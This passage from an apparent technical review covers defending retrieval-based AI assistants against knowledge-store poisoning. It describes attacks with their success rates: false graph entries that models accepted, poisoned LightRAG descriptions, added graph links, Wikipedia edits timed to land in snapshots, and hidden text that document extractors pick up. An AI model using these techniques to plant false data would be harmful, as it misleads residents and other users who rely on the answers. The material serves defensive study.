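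Wikipedia publishes copies of its content on a known schedule, so an attacker can make a malicious edit just before the copy and have it included before anyone reverts it. NSA recommends randomising the order in which pages are copied, or freezing edits until reviewers have checked them. The council's own rules avoid this weakness because nothing enters a build without approval. But if the council also copies pages from a partner's wiki, someone should approve the copied text itself, not just the wiki as a source, because the wiki's pages could change before build day.

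### The release pointer and old snapshots

The release pointer is the only part of the store that has to change for the new income limit to reach residents. It contains only a snapshot number and the hash of that snapshot's manifest, so changes to it are easy to restrict and log. Updating the pointer switches snapshots all at once, and each question should use a single snapshot throughout. Otherwise the model might receive grant rules from snapshot 42 and guidance from snapshot 41, with different limits.

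An attacker who gains control of the pointer can point it back at snapshot 41, which has a valid signature but an outdated limit. They can't make the assistant accept an altered snapshot, because the signature check would fail. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, a checker that relied only on signatures and hashes rejected an altered passage and an altered manifest. However, it accepted an older package, a reissue of the current one, an expired one and one built for a different embedding model. It also accepted two packages signed with a key that the publisher had revoked.

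The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates securely, addresses this problem. It makes no assumptions about what the files contain, so it can distribute snapshots of reference data too. It divides signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | Where the key should be |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that are valid for every role | Offline |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files | Offline |
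| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash and version number of the snapshot role's list | Online, signing automatically at short intervals |

The council's manifest corresponds to the targets list. The snapshot role matters if several departments sign their own lists, because it stops an attacker from combining an old list from one department with a new list from another. The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it is kept on a connected machine, but it can't approve a changed file by itself.

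The application starts with a trusted copy of the root list. It then fetches the timestamp, snapshot and targets lists in that order, and checks each one's signatures, version number and expiry date. In simplified form, it accepts a list only if

$$n_{\text{new}} \ge n_{\text{seen}} \quad\text{and}\quad t_{\text{expiry}} > t_{\text{start}},$$

where $n_{\text{seen}}$ is the highest version number it has accepted before and $t_{\text{start}}$ is the time when the update began. Finally, it checks the files against the hashes in the targets list.

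The first condition blocks rollback. Once the assistant has accepted version 42, it refuses 41, even though the signature on 41 is genuine. The assistant therefore has to store the number of the last version it accepted somewhere that survives a restart. Many web applications now start with a blank disk each time, so the council would have to keep the number elsewhere, out of reach of whoever controls the pointer. The condition also means the council can restore old text only by publishing it again under a new number.

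The second condition deals with an attacker who hides snapshot 42 from the assistant. If the timestamp expires after a day, the assistant will detect within a day that it has received no fresh one, provided its clock is right. Checking version numbers can't reveal the attack, because the assistant receives nothing newer than 41.

*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from the software-signing project Sigstore, describes these regular re-signings as the most controversial part of the framework because they address a fairly narrow threat. They also add a point of failure. If the timestamp service breaks down over a weekend, the assistant has to either stop answering or use data it can't confirm is current, and The Update Framework leaves that choice to the operator. For income limits that change once a year, a timestamp that lasts a week might be a sensible compromise.

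An attacker who briefly holds the signing keys could exploit version numbers by publishing a list with an enormous one. The application would then treat every genuine update as a rollback. The holders of the root keys can fix this by replacing the stolen timestamp and snapshot keys, which makes the application delete the version numbers it has stored for those roles.

### The University of New Mexico's knowledge store

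The University of New Mexico's research computing centre, CARC, has built a simpler store for an AI assistant that helps with support requests. CARC (2026) keeps the store's articles as text files in a Git repository. A program splits them at their headings and builds an index in a single database file, with a content hash for each article.

The search server gives AI agents one tool for searching and one for reporting the state of the index. Neither can write, and CARC deliberately left out an ingestion tool, so an assistant built this way has no equivalent of the council's "save this correction" tool. By default, searches return only articles with the status "approved". The operator decides at launch whether the server may also return drafts or articles meant for staff, and agents cannot change that setting through a request.

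The index is less fixed than a snapshot because ingestion updates it in place. An ordinary update skips articles whose hash hasn't changed, so it would miss a passage that someone had altered directly in the index. CARC's program has an option for a full rebuild, which should remove the alteration.

Review varies with the source of the text. For the first 11 articles based on real support requests, staff compared each draft with the original request. They approved 10, some after corrections, and dropped one because it named a cause that no one had confirmed in the request. For the centre's public documentation, the rule is "Publication is the review", and the import program marks pages as approved unless they carry a draft or deprecated label.

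However, pages aren't always reviewed before publication. According to CARC's *Contributing to these docs*, an AI agent produced the pages migrated from an older set of tutorials, and these are "intentionally unverified" until a member of staff confirms them. CARC's *For AI agents* tells agents to treat any page without a "verified" field as unverified. The import rule doesn't distinguish verified from unverified pages, so an AI-written page that nobody has checked can enter the store as approved. For later edits, the contribution guide describes a proposal, an automated check of form (for missing fields, for example) and a merge. It doesn't require a second person to approve the edit.

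An update to the store on 9 September 2026 shows that the written process is not always followed. It added three articles for new users, based on a staff member's answers, and recorded the author as the reviewer. No second person approved the text, and the repository lists the automated check for that update as cancelled. The update's description does report a comparison with CARC's existing fact sheets, which supported every figure except one. The article labels that figure as a staff statement that nobody has confirmed by observation. For imported pages, CARC could fix the lack of review without new software by importing any page that lacks a named human reviewer as a draft, since its search already excludes drafts by default.

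## Which attacks does removing runtime writes stop, and which remain?

A read-only store prevents one resident's message from changing what the assistant tells the next resident, provided that nothing a resident or the model can reach while the assistant is running has permission to change the stored data. This holds even if an attacker takes full control of the model, because the model has only the permissions that the council gave the program around it.

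### The argument and its four premises

Let $X$ be everything stored that an answer depends on, and let $F(Q, X)$ be the answer to a question $Q$. When the council releases a snapshot, $X$ has the value $x_0$. Residents then send $n$ messages, some of them perhaps malicious. If no action at runtime can change $X$, it still equals $x_0$ afterwards, so the next resident gets

$$F(Q, X_n) = F(Q, x_0),$$

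which is the answer they would have got if nobody had used the assistant before them. (Models choose their words partly at random, so strictly it is the probability of each answer that stays the same.)

The argument doesn't show that $x_0$ is correct, and removing runtime writes doesn't protect a resident whose own conversation contains malicious text. A resident who pastes in a scam email with hidden instructions may still get a harmful reply, but the email won't affect the next resident's reply.

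The argument needs four premises:

1. The read-only data includes everything stored that can affect a later answer.
2. No account, key or tool that the running assistant can reach is able to change that data.
3. The hosting platform enforces this limit even if an attacker controls the assistant's program.
4. Nothing that the assistant or its users write at runtime enters a later snapshot without approval.

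The first premise is easy to break by accident. The council could publish its rules as a snapshot and forget that the assistant also searches a separate store of notes from the "save this correction" tool. A cache of earlier answers, which some applications keep to avoid running the model again, could cause the same problem. If a malicious message makes the assistant say 35,000 and the cache keeps that answer, later residents may get it too.

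The index-building job is the main threat to the second premise. If the job runs on the assistant's machine and leaves its database password there, an attacker who controls the assistant can use the password. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues warn of a similar problem in cloud systems, where a program can inherit a valid access token that an earlier login left in a cache.

The third premise rules out relying on instructions. A system prompt that tells the model never to save corrections doesn't remove its permission to save them.

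The fourth premise matters because residents' text can get back into the store through ingestion. If the assistant can send emails on a resident's behalf, a hijacked model could email the grants mailbox to say that the limit has risen to 35,000. The next build would take in that message, even though the model never wrote to the store directly. The same could happen if staff turned chat transcripts into a page of common questions without checking the answers.

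If all four premises hold, removing runtime writes and requiring approval has these effects on the six write paths:

| Write path | Effect | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Editors | Narrowed | Get a false edit past the approver, or work with the approver |
| Document upload | Narrowed | Submit a false document that an approver accepts |
| Synchronised mailbox | Stopped if the council drops it as a source, otherwise narrowed | Send an email that an approver accepts for the next build |
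| "Save this correction" tool | Stopped if the council removes the tool and its old notes | Nothing by this route |
| Index-building job | Narrowed | Tamper with the job's code or software and poison the next snapshot |
| Administrator's account | Untouched | Change permissions, or publish a false snapshot |

Only dividing the credentials among several people limits the administrator.

The Copilot and Slack attacks both depended on the application automatically ingesting a stranger's message, so an approval step would at least have given a person the chance to reject it. A read-only store makes it harder to plant a passage, but once the passage is in the snapshot, attacks such as PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG succeed as often as they would without the store.

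Researchers have paid little attention to defending the routes that remain. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues surveyed, 42 describe attacks that begin by poisoning the store. Only four of the 56 defence papers propose defences that mainly protect the store, and two of those four describe ways to trace a wrong answer to the responsible passage after the damage has occurred.

### Oracle Poisoning and the limits of read-only access

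In May 2026, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues reported attacks on the 42-million-entry knowledge graph described earlier. The graph describes a large body of software, including which functions call which others and which packages each project depends on. Its AI agents shared a database session with write access, so anyone who could log in to the agents' query tool could also change the graph.

The researchers called their attack Oracle Poisoning because agents treat the graph as an oracle, a source they trust without checking. In one of six scenarios, they added three entries describing a chain of functions. The first function received a user's request, the second removed anything dangerous from it, and the third queried a database. The second function did not exist in the real code. Before the change, an agent said it could not confirm any such protection. Afterwards, it concluded that the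 risk of SQL injection, in which text typed into a form runs as a database command, appeared to be under control.

In another scenario, the researchers added no entries and edited only the properties of an existing function, so that the graph falsely recorded a review by the security team. Of the six scenarios, this is the most similar to changing 30,000 to 35,000 in a genuine passage. Models saw the old and new properties together, but three still accepted the false record in 97–100% of trials, because such a change looks like an ordinary update. Keeping old versions helps people investigate, but a model that receives both versions may still believe the newer one.

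The main experiment used the fictitious function. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each had 30 trials in which they called a tool and received the false entries. One trial timed out, and the model accepted the false claim in all 269 others. Six of those answers, all from Claude Sonnet 4.6, accepted the claim but added caveats. If they are not counted as acceptances, that model's acceptance rate was 80%. Results matched when the tool queried a live poisoned database. All nine models also accepted a fake package entry in every trial.

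These figures depend heavily on the question. The researchers had asked the models to answer yes or no on whether the code was protected. When they asked three of the models to analyse its security in general, acceptance fell to 3%, 7% and 55%. Crude fakes, such as a function called "hack_sanitize_v2", fooled none of the three models tested. Models also mostly rejected planted code that was obviously insecure. A false income limit would probably avoid these difficulties, since residents ask for the figure directly and 35,000 looks as plausible as 30,000.

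Read-only access doesn't depend on how readily a model accepts what it reads, so the defence still applies even though all nine models are now out of date. The graph's database already supported read-only accounts, and Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues say that switching an agent's tool to one typically takes a single configuration change. They report no success rate for this defence, but none is needed because the database rejects the write whatever the agent attempts.

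According to the same researchers, attackers can still poison the graph through the ingestion process that builds it, direct administration of the database, or a compromised supplier. Their assessment of the code-search product Sourcegraph and its assistant, Cody, shows how the ingestion route could work. An attacker with access to a company's automated build system could upload a false index of its code, which Cody would then treat as authoritative. The researchers relied on public documentation and did not attack the product. If they are right, giving Cody a read-only account would not prevent this attack, because the attacker uploads the index without using Cody's account.

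The researchers checked the original system again after their experiments. The graph had grown to 42.3 million entries, and the shared write access was still there.

A change to the source code would normally need another programmer's approval and leave a permanent record in the code's history, but an attacker could change the graph that described the code without either. The agents answered from the graph, so the controls on the code gave them little protection.

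### Poison in descriptions that the index generates

Derived data can also defeat a system that checks every passage against an approved list. In the master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (November 2026), Yingyan He tested such a system on the UK government's guidance for building regulations.

LightRAG is an open-source system that answers questions using both passages and a knowledge graph. During ingestion, an LLM reads each passage, picks out the things it mentions and the relationships between them, and writes a short description of each. LightRAG merges descriptions of the same thing from different passages. To answer a question, it puts passages and descriptions into the model's input. The test index held 850 passages, from which LightRAG had extracted 12,113 things and 22,751 relationships.

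The thesis uses 150 questions, mostly about numbers such as the minimum width of an escape stair. An attack counts as a success only if the answer contains the attacker's value, omits the correct one and is not a refusal. Planting five passages per question, written in the style of PoisonedRAG, succeeded for 33 of the 150 questions (22%). An attack aimed at the relationships in the graph succeeded for 22 questions.

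These rates are far lower than those in the original PoisonedRAG experiments. The scoring is stricter, and the model received up to 20 passages, so the planted passages appeared alongside the correct evidence instead of replacing it. Even so, about 60% of answers under the first attack lacked the correct value.

Strict scoring also misses some successful deception. One of the thesis's three invented amendment notices changed a stair width from 800 to 900 millimetres. The system repeated the false value in all 18 answers and said that this value had replaced the original rule. Many of those answers counted as correct because they also mentioned the old value.

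The most effective defence was a manifest of official documents with their content hashes. After retrieval, a filter scored passages from listed documents high and all others low, so the others fell below the cutoff for the model's input. The test used an index poisoned by the relationship attack, with three answers to each question.

| Measure | No defence | Manifest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on 72 poisoned questions | 15.7% | 2.3% |
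| Correct answers on the same questions | 42.1% | 85.7% |
| Correct answers on 78 other questions | 89.7% | 92.3% |

Two other layers did worse. One compared the graph's relationships with a table of official values and had no measurable effect. The other checked each sentence of the answer against its cited sources and lowered the attack's success mainly by refusing to answer. Every combination of layers that included this check refused 69–80% of the poisoned questions.

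The filter kept planted passages from reaching the model. In one defended run, the search found about 55 of them per question, but none of the 2,876 passages that reached the model came from a planted document. Five of the 216 answers behind the 2.3% figure still gave the attacker's value, and none of the five cited a planted passage.

To find out how the poison got through, the experimenter captured the model's full input three times for each of two such questions from a later run. In all six captures, the false claim appeared in the graph descriptions but not in the passages. LightRAG had written those descriptions from the planted documents during ingestion, before the filter ran. The descriptions don't record which document they came from, so a filter that looks up documents in a manifest can't check them.

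A test with a genuine document points to the same route. It used 20 questions whose answers depended on a real 2026 amendment to the fire-safety guidance:

| State of the amendment | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Not in the index | 3 of 20 |
| In the index but missing from the manifest | 17 of 20 |
| In the index and listed in the manifest | 16 of 20 |

The second row shows no harm to a legitimate document that someone forgot to list because the filter did not keep the document out. For 14 of the 16 questions where the amendment's wording was distinctive enough to trace, that wording reached the model through the descriptions. It never appeared among the passages.

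The thesis covers one system and one commercial model, and two poisoned questions are too few to show how often descriptions contain poisoned content. But the weakness comes from the order of the steps, so other systems that summarise documents before checking them probably have it too.

In the housing example, the system might turn a stranger's email into a description that gives the household income limit as 35,000. Hiding the email from search would leave that description in use. Deleting the email might not be enough either if the system had already merged the email's claim with text from the official rules.

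To prevent this, He recommends deciding which documents to admit before indexing them. A clean build from approved text follows this advice, because the build job never reads the stranger's email and so can't derive anything from it. The snapshot's manifest should also list everything the assistant uses that someone could alter separately, including descriptions, summaries, embeddings and search settings. An LLM may still misread an approved document when it writes a description, and a hash won't reveal that mistake.

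### Links that change which records the model sees

Derived data also includes the links in a graph. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies stores to which several people or agents can add records and links. In the attack it describes, the model reads only genuine records, but the attacker's links change which ones it gets.

One of the systems they tested, HippoRAG2, starts its search from the things a question mentions, called seeds. It spreads a fixed amount of score outwards along the links, and the $k$ records that collect the most go to the model. A new link from a seed diverts some of that score. Let $\pi(s)$ be the score at seed $s$, $\mathrm{str}(s)$ the total weight of its existing links, and $\alpha$ the chance that the search returns to the seeds at each step. If the attacker adds a link of weight $W$ from each seed to a wrong record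 $w$, that record gains roughly

$$\kappa(W) = (1-\alpha)\sum_s \pi(s)\,\frac{W}{W + \mathrm{str}(s)}.$$

The wrong record gets in if

$$\pi(w) + \kappa(W) > m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the score of the lowest record that would otherwise have made the cut. In one example, the wrong record was 0.00076 short. Five links of weight 1 added 0.00079, and the record took fifth place.

Six added links changed the selection for up to half of the questions that HippoRAG2 answered through its graph. In another test, an agent had to identify a person from the records and send them money. Added links made it pay the wrong person in 22 of 499 cases it had previously got right. A check on who wrote each record passed all 22, because the records themselves were genuine.

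Making the links read-only removes this attack at runtime, but it also shuts out useful information if untrusted people supply some of what the system needs. Fei and colleagues tested a shared memory of two-person conversations in which more than half of one speaker's questions relied on something the other had said. Refusing the other speaker's contributions cut the share of relevant records retrieved from 39.5% to 21.5%. The housing-grant assistant would lose almost nothing, because residents don't write the grant rules.

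For memories that must accept writes, Fei and colleagues propose counting another person's links only where they touch that person's own records. In the two-person test, this restored the correct selection without reducing retrieval. The rule accepts an untrusted write but limits whose searches it can affect, whereas older integrity models such as Biba's would refuse the write.

A read-only store is still vulnerable to a version of the attack that works through ingestion. In one experiment, the attacker could only submit short passages, which HippoRAG2 automatically turned into links. For 36.5% of 200 questions, this changed which passages were selected, even though none of the attacker's passages were among them. It made 8 of 140 correct answers wrong. An approver who checks submissions for false figures might see no reason to reject such passages. Comparing search results from the old and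 new snapshots for common questions would be more likely to reveal the change.

### How a snapshot can preserve a false edit

A false statement that is online for only a few minutes can last for years if someone makes a permanent copy during that time. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes this risk for training data. Many language models had been trained on Wikipedia's scheduled copies, and those of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month.

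Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, so a false edit at a random time would seldom get into a copy. But the copying programs went through the articles in order of their ID numbers, at a steady pace. An attacker could work out from the previous copy when the programs would reach a particular article, usually to within about 30 minutes. A false edit enters the copy if

$$t_{\text{edit}} < t_{\text{copy}} < t_{\text{revert}}.$$

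Reverting the edit afterwards corrects the live article but leaves the copy unchanged.

Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves. They combined the errors in their predictions with records of how long past reversions had taken, and estimated that an attacker making one attempt per article could get false text into 6.5% of the English edition. *PoisonedRAG* cites this estimate. For 35 other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. These percentages only account for whether the edits would be timed successfully. Bans and limits on editing would probably prevent an attack on that scale, but an attacker interested in a few articles would not need to make so many edits.

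Before publishing, the researchers reported the weakness to Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, which acknowledged it. They suggested two measures much like those that the NSA later recommended, and estimated their effect on English Wikipedia. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them from an edit at a random time. Holding each copy back for corrections from trusted editors would catch 50% of malicious edits after five minutes and 90% after a day.

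The same paper describes a second attack, on datasets that listed the web addresses of images without storing the images. An attacker could buy an expired domain and replace the pictures there. Content hashes prevent this because a replaced picture no longer matches its hash. Six of the ten datasets in the study had started publishing hashes by the time the paper came out. Hashes don't help when a copy of Wikipedia is made while false text is on the page, because the hash is computed with the false text already included.

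The council faces the same risk if it copies material from elsewhere. Suppose someone changes the income limit on a partner's web page to 35,000, and the council copies the page into snapshot 42 before the partner corrects it 20 minutes later. If the approver misses the false figure, the assistant will keep telling residents that the limit is 35,000 until the council replaces the snapshot. With hourly synchronisation, the error would probably disappear the same day.

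Snapshots therefore give an attacker fewer opportunities, but a successful attack can last longer. The council could wait a few days after copying a page, then compare the copy with the source again before releasing it. This would catch most edits that the partner quickly reverts, but each time the limit really changed, the assistant would give residents the old figure for those few days.

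## Can review catch poisoned content before it is published?

When the running assistant can't change its own data, an attacker who wants it to quote a false income limit of 35,000 has to get that figure past the officer who approves the next snapshot. The officer might never see the false text, might believe it, might overlook one changed digit, or might face more changes than anyone could read.

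### Text that reaches the index but not the reviewer

A reviewer usually opens a document in Word, Excel or a PDF viewer. The ingestion program uses an extractor to pull the text out of the same file, and that text doesn't always match what the reviewer sees. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) tested ten widely used extractors on Office files with marked text in many different places. In 19 kinds of place, at least one extractor returned text that a reader wouldn't see by default, such as hidden rows or words beyond the edge of a slide. In another 12, at least one left out text that a reader would see, such as footers and footnotes.

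The text a reviewer sees can also differ from the text an extractor returns. In one of Li's spreadsheets, a cell holds 1,000,000, but its number format displays thousands, so Excel shows $1,000. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned 1,000,000. In a Word file, a hidden "un" comes just before the visible word "authorized", and an extractor that reads hidden text returns "unauthorized". The same trick could put a hidden "in" before "eligible" in the grant rules, so that the officer approves "eligible" and the assistant receives "ineligible".

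In October 2026, Li tried five attacks of this sort on eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot. None of the files contained instructions to the model. In 64% of 400 trials, the product gave the attacker's version without mentioning any discrepancy.

A better model would probably not help, because the damage happens during conversion. Li gave the extracted text from four of the attacks directly to GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, and all three gave the attacker's answer every time. Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items, and they matched because the extractor had inflated those too. A model that screens documents for errors would have the same problem if it saw only the extracted text.

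PDF files store the shapes on the page separately from the characters that a program extracts. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) found 25 ways to make the two differ, each of which worked on at least one of 16 PDF tools. One uses an accessibility feature that attaches alternative text to visible words, so a page could display 30,000 while some extractors return 35,000. This method worked on half of the ten tools that both display and extract text, but on none of the six text-conversion pipelines.

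Detectors such as *PhantomLint* (2025) look for hidden text, which an attacker might colour to match the background, place off the page or make fully transparent. Liu and Ming point out that filters for hidden text miss attacks in which everything on the page is visible and only the extracted version is wrong.

### Approving the text that the assistant will read

Converting files to plain text before approval closes most of this gap, provided the build job indexes exactly the text that the officer approved. If the job extracts the text again from the original file, the assistant might read text that nobody approved.

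Reading the converted text doesn't reveal what the conversion left out, though. Another of Li's files is a manual whose footer gives the maximum safe pressure for a pump. Some extractors drop footers, and an officer who read only the output would have no reason to suspect that the limit was missing. Someone therefore has to compare the converted text with the displayed page, at least when a document first enters the store.

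Software can do part of this comparison. Li's defence, Prism, uses the file's formatting rules to work out what a reader would see, and can report where an extractor's output differs from that. It recovered the displayed content for all five attacks and for 28 other files that Li made. It raised false alarms on 5 of 193 ordinary documents. It doesn't yet cover some spreadsheet content, such as text in charts, and text half a point high evaded its main check.

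Rejecting every file with hidden text or unusual number formats would create a lot of work, because both are common. In Li's sample of 2,229 real files, 7% of Word documents contained hidden text, and 7% of spreadsheets displayed at least one value that differed materially from the stored one.

Keeping the grant rules in a format such as Markdown or CSV is easier, since a viewer shows nearly the same characters as the file contains. The officer should still read the raw text, because *CrackedPDFs* (2026) notes that HTML comments can disappear from a rendered page but remain in what the model receives. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for instructions planted in web content, includes a cleaning step for invisible and look-alike characters.

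### One changed number

Even with the right text on screen, the officer has to notice that 30,000 has become 35,000. A filter based on embeddings is almost no help, because changing a figure barely changes the embedding. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) altered figures in 12 passages in the style of government guidance, making 174 pairs of original and altered text. The average cosine similarity within a pair was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. Raising a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 gave a similarity of 0.9998.

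A filter that flagged similarities below 0.95 would have caught none of the 174 changes. A threshold of 0.98 would have caught one with the first model and three with the second. Larger changes were no easier to detect. Changing a figure by less than 1% moved the first model's embedding as far, on average, as changing it by more than 100%.

Patil also offers a proof. Suppose a passage has $n$ tokens, the figure takes up $t$ of them, and the embedding $\eta$ is the average of the tokens' representations. Changing the figure turns the passage $d$ into $d'$ and moves the embedding by at most

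$$\|\eta(d') - \eta(d)\| \le \frac{t}{n} B,$$

where $B$ is the largest change in any one token's representation. The size of the change in the figure doesn't appear in the bound. But the proof assumes that the other tokens' representations stay the same, and in models of this kind each one depends on the words around it. The measurements are better evidence than the proof.

The paper's main result, an average "sensitivity gap" of 1,459, is hard to interpret. Patil defines the gap as the change in the figure divided by the distance the embedding moves, so measuring the same edit in cents instead of dollars would make the gap 100 times larger. The average is also far too small to come from this formula, since a single $50,000 change would give a gap in the millions. Patil presumably used percentage changes.

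A line-by-line comparison of the old and new text makes the edit obvious:

```
- The household income limit is 30,000 a year.
+ The household income limit is 35,000 a year.
```

The officer has only one change to read. If the officer had to read the whole store instead, that would be about 400,000 words (2,048 passages of 200 words each), and the wrong figure of 35,000 would look like any other income limit. The officer would catch it only by remembering the right one.

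This method works less well when there is no earlier version to compare against, as with a new document or when the council first fills the store. An attacker can also hide one altered figure by reformatting a long document, so that the comparison marks every line as changed. *SeRe* (2026), a paper on security in code review, cites earlier warnings about tangled changes and reviewer fatigue. The council could require separate proposals for formatting and content changes, and have a program list every number that differs between the two versions.

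### Comparing figures with an independent source

A line-by-line comparison shows that the limit has changed, but not whether the council decided to change it. Patil's system, RAGShield, checks new figures against other documents. It finds the dollar amounts and percentages in each new document and uses 120 hand-written patterns to work out what each figure refers to. If a sentence doesn't name its subject, the program takes the subject from a nearby sentence. It then looks up that subject in a registry of figures from other sources, and flags the new figure if none of them agrees. A separate check flags changes at unusual times of year, since tax and benefit figures normally change on a fixed schedule.

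For the main test, Patil took 2,742 passages from five publications of the US tax authority, the IRS. The program extracted 2,205 figures and sorted them into 199 distinct items, of which 86 appeared in at least two passages. Patil attacked each of the 86 in five ways. Four added $1, $100, $500 or $1,000 to the figure, and the fifth lowered it by about 3% to imitate the previous year's value. RAGShield detected all 430 attacks. A filter that used only embeddings missed 351 (82%).

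The paper's abstract says that embedding-based defences missed 79–90% of "the same attacks", but this range comes from a different test. That test used 100 attacks on a store of 1,012 passages, nearly all from a general question-answering benchmark. The embedding filter missed 79% of the attacks, and three published defences missed 88–90%. Patil rebuilt those three from their descriptions, so the originals might do better.

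The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because Patil, the only author, wrote the patterns, designed the attacks and attacked only figures that a second passage could confirm. The other 113 items had no second passage to confirm them, and a council's income limit might not have one either. When Patil tried to get past the patterns, 43 of 139 attempts succeeded, all by writing the figure in a form that the program didn't recognise, such as "fifteen thousand" or "$15.5K".

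It is also unclear how often RAGShield would raise false alarms. It flagged none of 100 ordinary passages, but those contained no government figures for it to check. A genuine rise in the income limit to 32,000 would contradict the older documents, so RAGShield would probably flag it until someone updated the registry.

The method also needs sources that the attacker hasn't reached. In a smaller test with three sources per figure, Patil reports 83% detection when all three were clean and 46% when all three were poisoned. The knowledge base *vouch* requires every claim to cite a source, but it lets agents register sources without approval, so whoever proposes a false claim can also supply the evidence for it. The officer could check the income limit against the signed minutes of the meeting that set it, provided the editor can't change those minutes.

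### Insiders and the second approver

Patil argues that signatures cannot stop an insider. If a system accepts any document with a valid signature, an insider with a valid key can change one figure in a genuine document and sign the result. The system accepts it, so the attack succeeds as often as it would without signatures.

This is true wherever one key is enough to publish a change. The council's editors can't approve their own changes, so an insider there would also have to deceive or recruit a second person.

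Wikipedia provides the best evidence that requiring approval keeps bad edits from readers. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran et al., 2022) studied 17 language editions that began to hold back edits from untrusted users until a trusted volunteer accepted them. It counted edits that readers could see and that someone later reversed. After the change, the monthly count fell by 1.8 standard deviations for editors without accounts and by 1.3 for all editors. The count leaves out false edits that volunteers accepted and nobody reversed.

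Trusted users' edits skipped review, and the count for returning registered editors did not change significantly. German Wikipedia automatically grants trusted status to accounts with at least 300 edits, of which at least 30 have comments. A patient attacker could meet that standard, so the council shouldn't exempt its experienced editors from review.

Two approvers might also notice more than one. If each has a probability $p$ of catching a false figure and they work independently, the probability that at least one catches it is

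$$1 - (1-p)^2,$$

which is 0.75 when $p$ is 0.5. But second checks are often not independent. In hospitals, two nurses commonly have to sign for a medicine, and *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a field study of children's wards, describes this as "performative at best". One nurse saw no reason to repeat the whole process for a dose that had been right on Wednesday. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, high workload and low perceived risk among the reasons that nurses skip the check.

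Hospital research has given mixed results on whether a second check reduces errors. For software, *SeRe* cites an analysis of 3,126 open-source projects in which thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities, but the number of reviewers made little difference. A second approver is therefore easier to justify as a barrier to one dishonest or compromised person than as a way to catch more mistakes. The council's second check could catch more mistakes if the second officer looked up the limit in the minutes and typed it in before seeing the proposed figure.

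### How often reviewers catch planted errors

Nobody seems to have published a detection rate for people who review an LLM application's reference data. The closest evidence comes from experiments that planted errors in software and medical papers.

*Less is More* (2022) reports an experiment in which 150 developers reviewed 160 lines of code with two security flaws. One flaw wrote passwords to a log file, and the other used an outdated method to protect them. Of the 33 developers who received no special instructions, 3% found the first flaw and 21% found the second. Of the 117 told to look for security problems, about 46% found the first and 62% the second. Some of those 117 also had a checklist, which made no significant difference.

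The council should therefore tell its approvers to look for deliberate falsification. An officer who thinks the job is to check spelling and layout may well approve a false limit. Even with clear instructions, though, many of the developers missed flaws in the material they reviewed.

Medical reviewers did worse. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) studied 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The researchers put nine major errors into each of three papers, and the reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 per paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review.

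In both experiments, reviewers had no earlier version to compare the material with. The results are therefore more relevant to approving a new document than a one-line edit. An officer who sees 30,000 replaced by 35,000 will probably notice the change, but may still accept it if it looks like a routine annual update.

### Screening by software and models

Automated screening can cover far more text than an officer can, but an officer who gets too many irrelevant warnings may start to ignore them all. *SeRe* cites a study of tools that scan code for security flaws, in which combining several tools found more flaws but 76% of the warnings were irrelevant.

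Published detection rates for model reviewers are mostly out of date. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* describes one study in which GPT-4 found 7 of 13 errors planted in research papers, about as many as human reviewers, and another in which it struggled to find major problems. Current models are much more capable and would almost certainly find more, but no one seems to have measured how often model reviewers catch poisoned reference data.

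Even a more capable model can't check a false but plausible limit of 35,000 against the council's decision if it is given only the new text. It could catch the error if it also had the minutes and the previous version. Without them, it is better suited to finding hidden instructions, contradictions within a document, and suspicious claims that an older rule no longer applies, like those in CorruptRAG's planted texts.

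The screening model also reads whatever the attacker wrote, which may include instructions to approve the document. It should therefore be able to flag or hold back a proposal, but not approve one.

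## Do defences at question time make a read-only store unnecessary?

If an officer approves a snapshot with a false income limit of 35,000, the error stays in the read-only store until the next release. A defence at question time could still prevent it from reaching residents. Each time someone asks a question, the defence checks the retrieved passages, or the answers the model draws from them, and tries to remove or outvote the false ones.

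There is a good case for relying only on defences at question time. They work on sources that no council could review or freeze, such as the live web. They don't need editors or approvers, and a developer can usually insert one between the retriever and the model without changing either. They may also limit the harm from poison already in the store, which closing write paths can't do. If they worked well enough, the council could keep its mailbox synchronised and skip the approvals.

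Most research on defences has focused on question time. Xu and colleagues surveyed work up to the end of April 2026 and sorted its 56 defence papers by where each one mainly acts. Twelve act during retrieval and 21 after it, although a few of these protect privacy. Another 19 control access to private data or limit leaks. The other four protect or repair the store, compared with 64 papers on attacks. Two of the four are the tracing methods mentioned earlier, one keeps a decentralised record of provenance and access rights, and one attaches cryptographic evidence of the source to each answer. Researchers may favour question-time defences partly because they can test a filter on a public dataset but need an organisation to test an approval process.

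### Removing passages that look out of place

The simplest approach is to drop retrieved passages that differ from normal ones. TrustRAG (2025) groups the passages by embedding and removes groups that look like an attack. RAGuard, another filter, checks how closely each passage matches the question and whether one half of the passage reads much less naturally than the other.

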